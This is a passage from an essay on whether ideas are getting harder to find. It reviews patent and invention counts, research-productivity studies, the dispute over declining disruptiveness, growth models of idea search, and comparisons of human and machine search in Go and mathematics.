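The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that in 2012 Woodley found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's series and figures from Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. That makes it less likely that the pattern is peculiar to Bunch and Hellemans, but separate lists can share the same bias towards older and more visible inventions.

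Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, used a much larger list. They had language models pick out English Wikipedia articles about technological innovations, which gave 54,079 innovations up to 1999. They stopped at 1999 to give Wikipedia's editors time to cover newer innovations. Innovations per head have risen enormously over the very long run, but recent trends differ between countries. Britain's rate was extraordinarily high during the first Industrial Revolution and has stagnated since. The rates in Germany and France declined after the Second World War. The rate in the United States has risen for more than two centuries.

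The American rise is hard to reconcile with Huebner's patent series, which also covers the United States and peaks in 1916. Wikipedia may favour inventions that its readers still use, and a language model may classify innovations differently from a historian. Buera and colleagues found that their counts agree fairly well with patents across countries between 1970 and 1999, and saw no strong bias towards English-speaking countries. Neither check shows whether Wikipedia covers inventions from the 1890s and the 1990s equally well.

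Some series depend on even stronger assumptions. *Inventive processes in nature* plots innovations per billion people. It takes the earlier points from a timeline of historic inventions but calculates the last two from patents, assuming that 2 per cent of applications are ever put to real use. Assuming 4 per cent would double both points.

### Huebner's projection since 2005

Nobody can check directly whether people reached 90 per cent of the economic limit in 2018, because the limit itself is estimated from Huebner's curve, but the number of inventions the curve predicts can be checked. If 7,198 events were 85 per cent of the total, about 1,300 remained, and people should have made roughly 420 of them between 2004 and 2018. The pace should have dropped to about 24 a year by 2024.

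Nobody seems to have extended the Bunch and Hellemans list to test Huebner's projection. CRISPR gene editing and mRNA vaccines are obvious recent candidates, but a list with room for hundreds of events could include both and still fit the projection. To refute it, a historian would need to apply the list's original standard of importance to the past two decades and find far more events than Huebner projected.

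The patent series has not followed a bell curve. In 2019 the US Patent Office granted about 167,000 patents for inventions to US residents, or roughly 510 per million people, compared with fewer than 400 at the earlier peak. Patent law and companies' reasons for patenting have changed since 1916, so the higher rate doesn't prove that Americans were more inventive in 2019. For the same reason, the earlier decline is weak evidence that technology is close to its limit.

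Huebner also proposed a different explanation for his results, that people are approaching the limits of the human brain rather than the economic limit of technology. He argued that people already receive more information than they can process, so giving them more will not make them more inventive. He suggested that the rate of innovation might recover if people invented better ways to filter information, improved their own brains, or created artificial intelligence or a highly intelligent organism.

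Huebner's data fit both of his explanations equally well, but the two have opposite implications for whether people could exhaust the possible technologies before machines surpass them. If technology is near its economic limit, people have little left to invent and could finish first. If the limit is the human brain, there could be a great deal left to invent that only machines will find.

### How Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity

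Economists avoid having to list inventions by measuring what research achieves. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, start from a simple equation:

economic growth = research productivity × number of researchers

If an economy grows by 2 per cent a year with 1,000 researchers and still grows by 2 per cent with 2,000, research productivity has halved. Bloom and colleagues count researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of such workers the money could have hired.

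Computer chips are a well-known example of falling research productivity. The number of transistors that fit on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a growth rate of around 35 per cent a year. By 2014, sustaining that rate took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Research productivity therefore fell by about 6.8 per cent a year, which halves it every ten years.

Bloom and colleagues found similar declines elsewhere. Research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year for seed yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, and at a similar rate for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. In case these examples were unusual, they also examined companies listed on the stock market. Research productivity fell in more than 85 per cent of these, by an average of about 10 per cent a year.

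For the whole US economy, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses *total factor productivity*, the part of economic output that labour and capital don't explain. Its growth has been fairly steady or has slowed since the 1930s, while research effort has grown 23-fold. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. Most of the fall comes from the increase in research, and slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two. At that rate, sustaining the same growth for another century would take about 200 times as much research.

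These results depend on measuring ideas by percentage improvement. Going from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 counts as much as going from a billion to 2 billion. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors per chip grew by a factor of about 3 million, while the number of researchers grew by a factor of 18. In absolute terms, each researcher was adding over 100,000 times as many transistors in 2014 as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

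A falling percentage yield doesn't show that the supply of ideas is running out, although percentages are a sensible choice for economists, who usually measure living standards that way. If every researcher found one equally useful idea a year for ever, each new idea would add a smaller percentage to the total, so research productivity would fall on this measure even with an inexhaustible supply of ideas.

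Shkliarevsky (2022), in *Is Our Research Productivity in Decline?*, summarises the writer Alexey Guzey's argument that total factor productivity is not a reliable measure of innovation and that a few selected industries can't establish a general trend. Total factor productivity is the growth that remains after economists account for labour and capital, so it also reflects things like regulation and the quality of management. Guzey concludes that nobody really knows whether research productivity is falling. That seems too strong for chips, where output is easy to measure, but reasonable for the economy as a whole.

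### The burden of knowledge

Research could become less productive even if plenty of good ideas remained. The economist Benjamin Jones argues that new researchers have more to learn as knowledge accumulates. They can study for longer before they start, or specialise and rely on colleagues. Jones found signs of both. The age at which inventors first patent something has risen, and research teams have grown. He calls the growing amount to learn the "burden of knowledge" and thinks it could slow economic growth in the long run.

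Longer training can explain only a small part of the decline that Bloom and colleagues report. A researcher who starts at 25 and retires at 65 works for 40 years, and starting at 30 instead would shorten her career by an eighth. The loss would be greater if people have their best ideas young, but still far smaller than a factor of 41. Specialisation might reduce productivity more. If a useful combination requires knowledge from three fields and nobody knows more than one, somebody has to bring the right three people together without knowing what they will find.

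Machines would not have the same burden of knowledge. A person has to learn a field from the beginning, but engineers can copy a trained system as often as they like, and each copy starts with everything the original learned. If this burden is the main reason research productivity is falling, people will find it increasingly hard to finish searching the space of possible technologies, and machines will have a growing advantage over them.

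### More patents and less growth

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026, first appeared in 2025), Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues challenge the inference from slow growth to scarce ideas. They point out that Bloom and colleagues never observe ideas but infer them from growth. Fort and colleagues instead measure ideas by patents, and ask separately whether research still leads to patents and whether patents still lead to growth.

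One study matched patents to confidential US Census records covering private companies with employees from 1977 to 2021. Total research spending roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat, the same divergence that Bloom and colleagues describe. But patents per dollar of research rose, as did the number of breakthrough patents, whose text is unlike that of earlier patents but similar to that of later ones.

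Fort and colleagues also found that a 10 per cent increase in a company's research spending was associated with about 2.6 per cent more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.8 per cent more by the 2010s. These are correlations, so the extra spending may not have caused all the extra patents. Returns were diminishing less sharply than before, but at the later rate, doubling a company's research budget would still be associated with only about 39 per cent more patents.

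Where researchers looked partly explains the conflict with earlier studies. Among publicly listed companies, patents per dollar of research fell. Innovation has also moved from manufacturing to information and business services, and manufacturing's share of breakthrough patents dropped from 73 per cent to 12 per cent. A study of manufacturers or listed companies would therefore miss a growing share of new ideas.

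Issues in Science and Technology's *Beyond Patents* notes that the number of patents has soared without a matching rise in US productivity growth, and that companies' revenue per dollar of research has fallen by 65 per cent in 30 years. Fort and colleagues argue that patents haven't become less valuable, because their connection with companies' growth hasn't weakened. The growth that patents don't explain has declined, and one possible reason they give is that companies now gain less from each other's ideas.

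A steady connection between patents and sales doesn't quite settle the matter, because a company can use a patent to take customers from a competitor, which increases its own sales without adding anything to the economy. Fort and colleagues also acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and that unpatented ideas might matter more and be getting harder to find. Their results still weaken the case that technology is running out, because they show that growth can be slow even while the output of at least one kind of idea is rising.

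Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. If so, people could reach an economic limit without running out of good designs, because inventors couldn't get those designs to customers.

### The dispute over disruptive research

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that new papers and patents had become less *disruptive*, meaning less likely to replace the work they built on. They analysed almost 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents using the CD index, which depends on what later authors cite. If later authors cite a paper but not the older work in its reference list, the paper has apparently made the older work unnecessary. If they cite both, the paper has only added to the older work.

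The index is (F − B) / (F + B + R), where:

- F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references,
- B is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and
- R is the number that cite its references but not the paper.

A paper with seven citations of the first kind, three of the second and ten of the third would score (7 − 3)/20, or 0.2. Scores can range from −1 to 1.

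*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) reports a problem with papers that appear to have no references. Later work can't cite any of the paper's references if none are recorded, so B and R are both zero and a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. A bug in the plotting software left about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with this score out of the published charts, but they remained in the analysis.

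Most of these scores were mistakes. Holst and colleagues checked the original documents for random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents that had the maximum score of 1 and no recorded references. The databases had missed references in 93 per cent of the papers and 98 per cent of the patents. Such errors became less common over time, so average disruptiveness appeared to fall. When they removed the works with the maximum score, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents. The decline still appeared when they shuffled the citations at random while keeping the number of references for each work the same.

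Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), the original researchers, replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the decline persists even in their critics' own statistical model. They said their critics' data contained three times as many works without citations to earlier research as their own did. They also counted nearly 100 studies that found declining disruptiveness, including some that analysed text or products instead of citations.

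*Nature* published the criticism and a reply on 12 August 2026, and both sides claimed to have won. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, quotes him as saying that the remaining decline is as large as the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate. The critics' university, Vrije Universiteit Brussel, says in *VUB research reshapes the global debate on scientific innovation* that almost the entire decline disappears after correction. The paper's published title is more modest, stating that database errors "can partially drive" the decline, whereas the 2024 version called them its hidden drivers.

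In *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?*, Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023) attribute the apparent decline in disruptive patents to biased measurement and a change in US patent law. One source of bias is that the records leave out patents from before a certain year, so the first patents in the data seem to build on fewer earlier patents than they did. In an earlier version, *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023), they found that the number of highly disruptive patents had risen since 1980, especially in information technology.

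Errors probably exaggerated the original decline in disruptiveness, and it is unclear how much of it was real. Even a real decline would be weak evidence that people are running out of discoveries. Average disruptiveness can fall because researchers publish a larger number of modest improvements alongside the same number of disruptive ones. Disruptiveness is also different from usefulness. A cheaper battery that builds directly on existing chemistry may score low on disruptiveness and still change how people travel.

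### Old fields and new ones

Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, accepts most of what Bloom and colleagues found but rejects the idea that invention is nearly over. In *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*, he compares fields of research to mines. Any one can run out, but people keep discovering others, such as computing in the twentieth century and mRNA technology in the twenty-first. He also points out that ideas have been getting harder to find since the Stone Age, yet progress has sped up over most of history. People have become better at finding ideas because there are more researchers, with better education and tools.

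The economist Robert Gordon has argued that the great inventions of 1870 to 1970, such as electricity and cars, could happen only once. Crawford replies that this is true of every invention. He expects there will be something to invent as long as people have unmet needs. He may be right, but an unmet need doesn't guarantee that any technology could meet it. People have wanted perpetual motion machines for centuries, for example, but the laws of physics rule them out.

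Bloom and colleagues had already considered whether new fields could make up for declining old ones. Research productivity might fall in every field without falling overall if engineers keep moving to new fields, as they did from steam to electricity, then to the internal combustion engine and later to semiconductors. In that case, Bloom and colleagues argued, the same number of researchers should still produce the same growth across the whole economy. The same growth now takes far more researchers than it used to, so new fields have not fully made up for the old ones, at least in the United States since the 1930s.

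This limits Crawford's argument but doesn't refute it, since new fields can keep opening even if each one takes more effort to find and develop. However, his analogy with mines doesn't show that the supply is endless. Geologists can survey unexplored ground to estimate how much copper it holds, but nobody knows how to estimate how many fields like computing are still undiscovered. A long record of finding new fields gives us much more reason to expect another than to expect that there will always be one.

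Crawford mentions that artificial researchers might eventually overcome both the difficulty of finding ideas and the burden of knowledge, because people could create and train them cheaply. If inventors hand the search to machines because easy ideas are becoming scarce, machines will surpass people sooner.

### What could make yields fall

The simplest explanation for falling research productivity is that people have already found the best ideas. This is certainly true for some measures of performance. The most efficient electric motors, which are very large, waste less than 1 per cent of their electricity, so no research can make them 2 per cent more efficient. But research productivity has also fallen in computing, which is still far from Landauer's limit. Chipmakers are running into the size of atoms, so the fall can mean that they have nearly exhausted one way of building chips, but not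 the wider space of possible designs.

If human minds are the constraint, many technologies may remain that people will never find, or will find only very slowly. Older first-time inventors and larger teams are consistent with this explanation, but also with people running out of technologies to find, because harder problems might require more training and more people even if nobody had to learn any additional background.

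Institutions could also be to blame. Shkliarevsky lists researchers who attribute declining productivity to rigid hierarchies, political interference and a lack of real competition between ideas. Buera and colleagues' data give this some support. Innovation per head stagnated in Britain but rose in the United States, even though engineers in both countries face the same laws of physics and can read the same journals. If possible technologies were running out, both countries should be affected. Buera and colleagues warn against blaming institutions too readily, since Britain's did not obviously get worse, and the United States may simply have put more people and money into research.

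Some of the decline may also come from how people measure it. A growing population lowers Huebner's rate, each new idea adds a smaller percentage to a growing stock of ideas, and missing references made old papers look more disruptive than they were. These problems don't all affect the same studies, so no single correction would remove every sign of decline.

Several of these causes could operate at once, and they are hard to separate using records of human research because human minds and institutions produced all the data. Giving machines the same problems would help. If each improvement also took machines much more effort than the last, the space of possible technologies would be a likely cause. If machines kept making large improvements where people had almost stopped, the limit would more likely have been in people or the way they organised their work.

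## Growth models of how far human research could go

Records of past research can't show how much is left to invent, so economists have built models of the search for ideas. Each model needs an assumption about how good the undiscovered ideas are. Whether people ever run out of ideas depends largely on that assumption, and otherwise mostly on how many people are searching.

### Research as a series of draws

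In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) tries to explain why US research employment had risen sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. He models research as random draws from a distribution of possible production techniques. Each draw produces a technique of some quality, and producers use the best one found so far, so a new technique is useful only if it is better than all the earlier ones.

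Beating the best draw so far gets harder in a predictable way. After 999 draws, the chance that the next one is the best yet is 1 in 1,000, because each of the 1,000 is equally likely to be the best. *Recipes and Economic Growth* compares this with weather records. If the climate isn't changing, the thousandth day of measurement has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the hottest so far. On average, the first 1,000 draws contain about 7.5 records, counting the first draw, and the first million contain about 14.4.

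These figures are the same for any continuous distribution, so a ceiling on quality would change the size of improvements but not how quickly they become rarer.

Suppose a technique's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each new record then halves the remaining distance to 1, on average. The expected best quality after trying K techniques is K/(K + 1), or 0.999 after 1,000 techniques. If researchers had tried only 1,000 techniques out of 10^30, the best technique in the whole space would therefore be, on average, only about 0.1 per cent better than the best they had found.

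Now suppose quality follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The chance that a draw exceeds some quality q is e^(−q), so about one draw in 20 exceeds 3 and one in 22,000 exceeds 10, and any higher quality is possible. Each record beats the previous one by 1 on average, however good the previous one was. The expected quality of the best draw therefore equals the expected number of records, which is 7.5 after 1,000 draws and 14.4 after a million. It never stops rising, but each further gain of 2.3 takes ten times as many draws in total.

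### Kortum's thick tail

Kortum was trying to explain steady growth, which an exponential distribution would not have produced. If the number of draws from an exponential distribution grows by a fixed percentage each year, the best technique improves by a fixed amount, so its percentage growth slows. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994), an earlier version, shows that constant patenting and steady percentage growth together require a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding q is q^(−b). With b = 3, one draw in 1,000 exceeds 10 and one in a million exceeds 100. This distribution has a thick tail, meaning that very good techniques are much more common than in an exponential distribution.

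The expected best technique under four distributions is as follows:

| Distribution of quality | 1,000 draws | 1 million draws | 1 billion draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 0.999999999 |
| Normal, mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 21.3 |
| Pareto, b = 3 | 13.5 | 135 | 1,354 |

Kortum could not observe the quality of undiscovered techniques, so he worked out which distribution could have produced past growth. His model is therefore not independent evidence that the distribution's tail goes on for ever. It also has some trouble matching the data, because when he chose parameters that matched the share of people working in research, industrial research accounted for only 10 to 20 per cent of observed productivity growth.

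Steady growth in this model also depends on a growing population or a growing stock of skills. Patentable techniques get harder to find, and people keep looking for them only because a larger economy makes each one more valuable. Kortum notes that if population and skills stopped growing, the economy would reach a point where nobody chose to do research. Research would have stopped for economic reasons, even though there would still be an endless supply of better techniques to find.

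He assumed for simplicity that inventions never change the distribution. He suggested that successful research might instead create general knowledge that improves later draws, as the invention of the computer presumably did, but he left this for future work.

### Pairs that multiply faster than tests

In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) models new ideas as combinations of old ones, like plant varieties bred by crossing existing ones. He concludes that people's ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones ultimately limits growth more than their ability to generate ideas does.

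*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* shows why by continuing its example of 100 ideas, in which 1 per cent of pairs are viable. The number of untried pairs reaches 1.6 million in the sixth round and 153 million in the seventh. If each pair cost $1 million to test, the sixth round would cost $1.6 trillion, less than a tenth of US output in 2020. The seventh would take about seven years of output at that level, and the eighth, with 1.2 trillion pairs, would take 57,000 years.

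From then on, the supply of ideas no longer limits growth. If people spend a constant share of their income on testing pairs, and a constant share of the tests succeed, the economy grows at a steady rate. People always have something worthwhile to find, but the share of pairs they have tested falls towards zero, so the human-first claim is false in such a world.

This depends on the 1 per cent staying constant. According to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, Weitzman also considered what would happen if it changed. Growth can stop if ideas become harder to combine and are important enough to the economy, and it can become infinitely fast if they become easier to combine. Counting the pairs doesn't show which to expect.

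### A thin tail and a great many recipes

*Recipes and Economic Growth*, by Charles Jones, combines the two approaches. Jones also worked with Bloom on research productivity, and is not the Benjamin Jones who studied the burden of knowledge. The paper treats every possible selection from N ingredients as a recipe, as in Romer's chemistry set, and gives each of the 2^N recipes a random quality.

Ten ingredients give 1,024 recipes. If recipe quality follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, the best of them has an expected quality of 7.5. Twenty ingredients give about a million recipes and an expected best of 14.4, and 40 give about a trillion and an expected best of 28.3. Doubling the number of ingredients therefore nearly doubles the expected quality of the best recipe. If the number of ingredients researchers can use grows at a steady percentage rate, technology improves at the same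 rate, without the thick-tailed distribution that Kortum needed. A normal distribution also gives steady growth, at half the rate.

The two models make different predictions about patents. In Kortum's model, each successful idea is a proportional improvement, so a constant number each year is enough for steady growth. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, the improvements are smaller, so their number has to keep rising. Jones points out that annual numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have all risen substantially. This favours his model, although changes in patent law and in the pressure to publish may also have contributed to the rise.

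A more serious difficulty is the time and resources that testing would take. When researchers who have 80 ingredients add one more, they gain about 10^24 new recipes. Ten billion people testing one a second would need almost 4 million years to try them all, yet Jones assumes that researchers learn the quality of every new recipe when they add the ingredient. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that progress would slow if each test used up resources. It suggests reading the model as a two-stage search, in which people sort through the combinations at no cost and then spend money only on the promising ones. The mathematician Henri Poincaré described his own work similarly, saying that useless combinations never entered his mind.

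Nobody knows how far this ability extends. The essay describes a model by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl in which researchers get worse at sorting combinations as the number of combinations grows, so progress slows but never stops. They expect artificial intelligence to face the same difficulty eventually, if only because 266 ideas have as many combinations as the observable universe has atoms.

### How much the assumed tail decides

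*Recipes and Economic Growth* also works out what happens when the distribution changes and everything else stays the same. The number of ingredients grows by the same percentage every year in each case:

- With a normal or exponential distribution, the best recipe improves by a steady percentage.
- With a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of quality is normally distributed, growth keeps getting faster.
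- With a Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for human lifespans and which has a very thin tail, the best recipe improves by a fixed amount each year, so percentage growth dwindles towards zero.

With a uniform distribution, which the paper mentions only in passing, growth would also gradually fall to zero, because the best recipe would approach the distribution's upper limit.

Past progress is a poor guide to which of these is right. Suppose quality follows the exponential distribution above, except that the laws of physics cap it at 20, so any higher draw counts as 20. After a million draws, the expected best is still 14.4, and the chance that anyone has hit the cap is about 1 in 500. A historian with a perfect record of all million draws would almost certainly find no sign of a cap. After a billion draws, the chance that researchers have reached it is 87 per cent.

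Evidence of a ceiling therefore has to come from outside the record of research, as Carnot's formula for the maximum efficiency of a heat engine did, but most technologies have no such formula.

### The knowledge equation

Economists often leave out the individual draws and write an equation for the growth of knowledge:

dA/dt = a·S·A^(1−b)

Here A is the stock of knowledge, measured by how productive it makes the economy, S is the number of researchers, and a is a constant. The positive exponent b determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, a·S·A^(−b). Each time A doubles, the growth rate per researcher falls by a factor of 2^b.

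In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) uses a slightly more general version. He takes b to be about 3, based on the case studies by Bloom and colleagues, so doubling A cuts research productivity to an eighth.

The knowledge equation can be derived from Kortum's thick tail, although no distribution appears in it. With a Pareto distribution, the best technique after K draws is proportional to K^(1/b), so A^b rises by the same amount with each draw. If every researcher makes one draw a year, this gives the knowledge equation. Economists who use it have therefore assumed that better ideas never run out. If quality were instead uniform between 0 and 1, the equation would be dA/dt = S(1 − A)², and growth would stop as A approached 1.

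With a constant number of researchers, the knowledge equation is easy to solve. The rate of change of A^b is b·A^(b−1)·dA/dt, which equals abS, a constant. So

A^b = A₀^b + abSt

where A₀ is the present stock of knowledge. A has no upper limit, but it rises more and more slowly. If b is 3 and growth starts at 1 per cent a year, A takes 233 years to double, compared with 70 years at a steady 1 per cent. Doubling again takes almost 1,900 years more.

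If the number of researchers instead shrinks at a steady rate η, so that S = S₀e^(−ηt), the solution is

A^b = A₀^b + (abS₀/η)(1 − e^(−ηt))

The final bracket approaches 1, so A approaches a ceiling of A₀(1 + bg/η)^(1/b), where g is the initial growth rate. If b = 3 and g and η are both 1 per cent, the ceiling is 1.59 (the cube root of 4) times the present level.

The ceiling exists because knowledge depends on the total amount of research people ever do, and that total is limited by the shrinking number of researchers, even though ideas never run out. If the number of researchers falls by 1 per cent a year, all future research adds up to what today's researchers would do in 100 years if their number stayed the same.

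### Halving every 13 years

A simple extrapolation from the finding that US research productivity has halved about every 13 years suggests that human research will become almost useless within another century.

In the model, however, research productivity falls only when people find new ideas. With b = 3, it halves whenever A rises by 26 per cent, which takes 13 years if A grows by 1.8 per cent a year. If everybody stopped doing research for a century, A would not change, and the next idea would be no harder to find afterwards.

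The time research productivity takes to halve therefore lengthens as growth slows. With a constant number of researchers and growth starting at 1 per cent, research productivity would halve after 33 years, again after another 67, and again after another 133. If the number of researchers declined by 1 per cent a year, research productivity would never fall by more than a factor of 4. Projecting the 13-year halving time over a century makes sense only if we also expect the number of researchers to grow fast enough to keep A rising at its old pace.

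### Jones's empty planet

Jones wrote *The End of Economic Growth?* because the number of researchers may well shrink. In the 2019 United Nations data he used, fertility was 1.8 births per woman in the United States, 1.7 in China and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. A stable population needs slightly more than two. If women everywhere had 1.5 children on average, and a generation lasted 30 years, the world's population would eventually shrink by about 1.1 per cent a year.

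Jones's model treats everyone as a potential source of ideas, so the number of researchers shrinks with the population. If the population falls by 1 per cent a year and productivity initially grows by 1 per cent a year, income per person levels off about 60 to 90 per cent above its present level. The higher figure allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, so losing some of them does less harm. Even if ideas did not get harder to find (b = 0), income would level off at about 2.7 times its present level. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet" because living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes.

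He says productivity would cover half the distance to its ceiling in 85 to 133 years. His formula gives those figures only if the population shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year. At 1 per cent, the time is about 49 to 73 years, so most of what people would ever discover would come fairly soon.

Jones also lets families choose how many children to have. Parents in his model ignore the benefit that their children's ideas bring to everyone else, so they have fewer children than would be best for their own descendants. A government could correct this, for example with a subsidy for having children, and the population and living standards could then grow for ever, but only if it acts before productivity growth falls below about 0.1 per cent a year. After that, there is so much knowledge for each remaining person that the ideas of a few more children add very little, and even families that took full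 account of those ideas would choose a path that ends in a shrinking population. If productivity growth starts at 1 per cent a year and the population falls by 0.5 per cent a year, his equations imply that this point is about 240 years away.

### Population projections and objections

The population decline that Jones describes is still decades away for the world as a whole. In 2024, the United Nations expected the world's population to rise from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall by less than 0.1 per cent a year to about 10.2 billion in 2100. The countries that do most research may shrink earlier, but people elsewhere could do the research instead.

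The number of researchers can also grow while the population falls. Kenny (2023), in *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking*, points out that far more people are educated than have the opportunity to innovate, and he argues for radically less discrimination in who gets that opportunity. This could help a great deal, but only for a time, because the share of people doing research can't exceed 100 per cent. If the number of researchers increased tenfold overnight and then fell by 1 per cent a year, the ceiling on A, with b = 3, would rise from 1.59 to about 3.1 times its present level. Kenny thinks that population, education and technology are all approaching the top of their curves. He expects progress to slow considerably but not to stop while there are still people.

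Better education could in principle make up for falling numbers, but Jones thinks this is unlikely because every child starts from scratch. Sixteen years of schooling may bring each generation to the same high level. For skills to grow exponentially, though, the same 16 years would have to achieve more with every generation, and he knows of no data that show this.

Low fertility may not last either. Jones mentions that groups with large families could become a growing share of the population, and cites research on Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, where fertility has exceeded seven births per woman in recent decades. Medicine might also reduce deaths enough for the population to grow despite few births, and automation could produce ideas without more people. He says his results are not a forecast.

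The model may also be too optimistic, since it assumes that knowledge is never lost. Jones cites the economist Michael Kremer, who noted that Tasmania's stock of technology declined over thousands of years. Kremer thought such losses probably had limited importance for the world as a whole. But if knowledge decayed at a constant rate while the population shrank, living standards would eventually fall.

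### How long human researchers would need

To see whether human search could be fast enough, suppose, generously, that everything still worth finding would only double A. The time that people would need depends mainly on the number of researchers, as these figures for b = 3 and initial growth of 1 per cent show:

| Number of researchers | Time for A to double | Time for A to rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|
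| Grows by 4 per cent a year | 58 years | 180 years |
| Stays constant | 233 years | 33,300 years |
| Shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year | Never (A stops at 1.91 times its present level) | Never |
| Shrinks by 1 per cent a year | Never (A stops at 1.59 times its present level) | Never |

The first row assumes that research effort keeps growing by roughly 4 per cent a year, as it has in the United States since the 1930s. That would require ten times as many researchers after 58 years and more than a thousand times as many after 180. The world's population is not expected to grow by more than about a quarter, so nearly all the increase in the first 58 years would have to come from a larger share of people doing research. Reaching the 180-year figure would require either an enormous increase in population or machines that do the research.

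These times come from an equation that assumes a thick tail with no upper limit, and a low ceiling would change them. In the uniform example, the first 1,000 draws take researchers to within 0.1 per cent of the best possible technique, so a later decline in the number of researchers would hardly matter. People are most likely to finish first in this case, which may already describe large electric motors. But the models give no reason to think it describes technology as a whole.

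It is also hard to estimate how much A would grow if people discovered every possible technology. While the number of transistors on a chip grew 3-million-fold, productivity in the US economy less than doubled, because chips are only one of many things that people use. So to estimate a ceiling for A, an economist would need to know both how far each technology is from its physical limit and how much each improvement would be worth, including improvements in technologies that nobody has thought of yet.

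## People and machines searching the same design spaces

Machine searches can sometimes show how much people have left to find, which growth models can't. If a machine searches a design space that people have worked on for decades and finds something better, people had not exhausted it. If it finds nothing better, people may have exhausted the space, or both may have missed a better design. Such comparisons also give some idea of how soon machines might surpass people.

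### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a board game in which two players surround territory with black and white stones. Other programs stronger than any person followed within about a year. People had played Go for more than 2,000 years, and professionals had studied it for centuries, so many players would have guessed that people had already found most of what mattered in it.

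Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured how human play changed across 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used the program KataGo to simulate 10,000 game patterns for each move, and scored the move by comparing the player's chance of winning after it with the chance after KataGo's preferred move.

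The quality of human Go moves hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo. Players also began to depart from previously played sequences earlier in the game. Until 2016, these novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than familiar ones on an index of move quality, after adjusting for differences between players, but afterwards the gap was 0.09.

Memorising the programs' moves doesn't explain all of the players' improvement. About 60 per cent of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, and by move 21 nearly every game differed from any played before. Every professional could study the programs, so Shin and colleagues had no comparison group, and something else may have contributed. KataGo's scores may also favour players who have learned its style.

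Even so, professionals were not close to exhausting the game, although their performance stayed flat for 66 years, as we would expect if they had been. As with solid glass fibre, a long plateau in human performance was weak evidence that the search was over.

Go programs hadn't exhausted the game either. In Arab News' *Will artificial general intelligence really be the ‘last invention’?*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey recalls that in 2023 an amateur could reliably beat the best programs by steering them into unusual positions. People had help finding this weakness from another program, which researchers had trained to look for it.

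### AlphaEvolve on open problems

Some problems in mathematics are closer to design than Go is. They ask for an object with certain properties, such as the tightest packing of a set of shapes, and anyone who constructs a better one sets a new record. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system for finding such objects:

1. A person writes a simple starting program and a second program that scores the results.
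2. Language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, propose changes to the starting program.
3. The scoring program runs each new version and gives it a score.
4. The system keeps the better versions and starts the next round from them.

For many problems, the system evolves a program that searches for answers. Each version of the program might get 1,000 seconds to improve on the best answer found so far. People choose the problem but the system devises the search method, so what it finds counts here as a machine's discovery.

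Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known result on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. Some improvements were tiny. On a problem Paul Erdős posed about overlapping sets of numbers, the best known value fell by about one part in 190,000, from 0.380926 to 0.380924. The side of the smallest known hexagon that holds a certain number of smaller ones fell by 1.5 per cent, from 4.000 to 3.942.

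Another record concerned the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. In three dimensions the answer is 12. In 11 dimensions the best known arrangement had 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, points out that the proven upper limit is 868, so nobody knows how much the record can still be improved.

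Novikov and colleagues think that many of the results AlphaEvolve matched but did not beat are already the best possible. If so, people had finished searching those spaces without having proved it. But a match could also mean that the same obstacle stopped both people and the machine.

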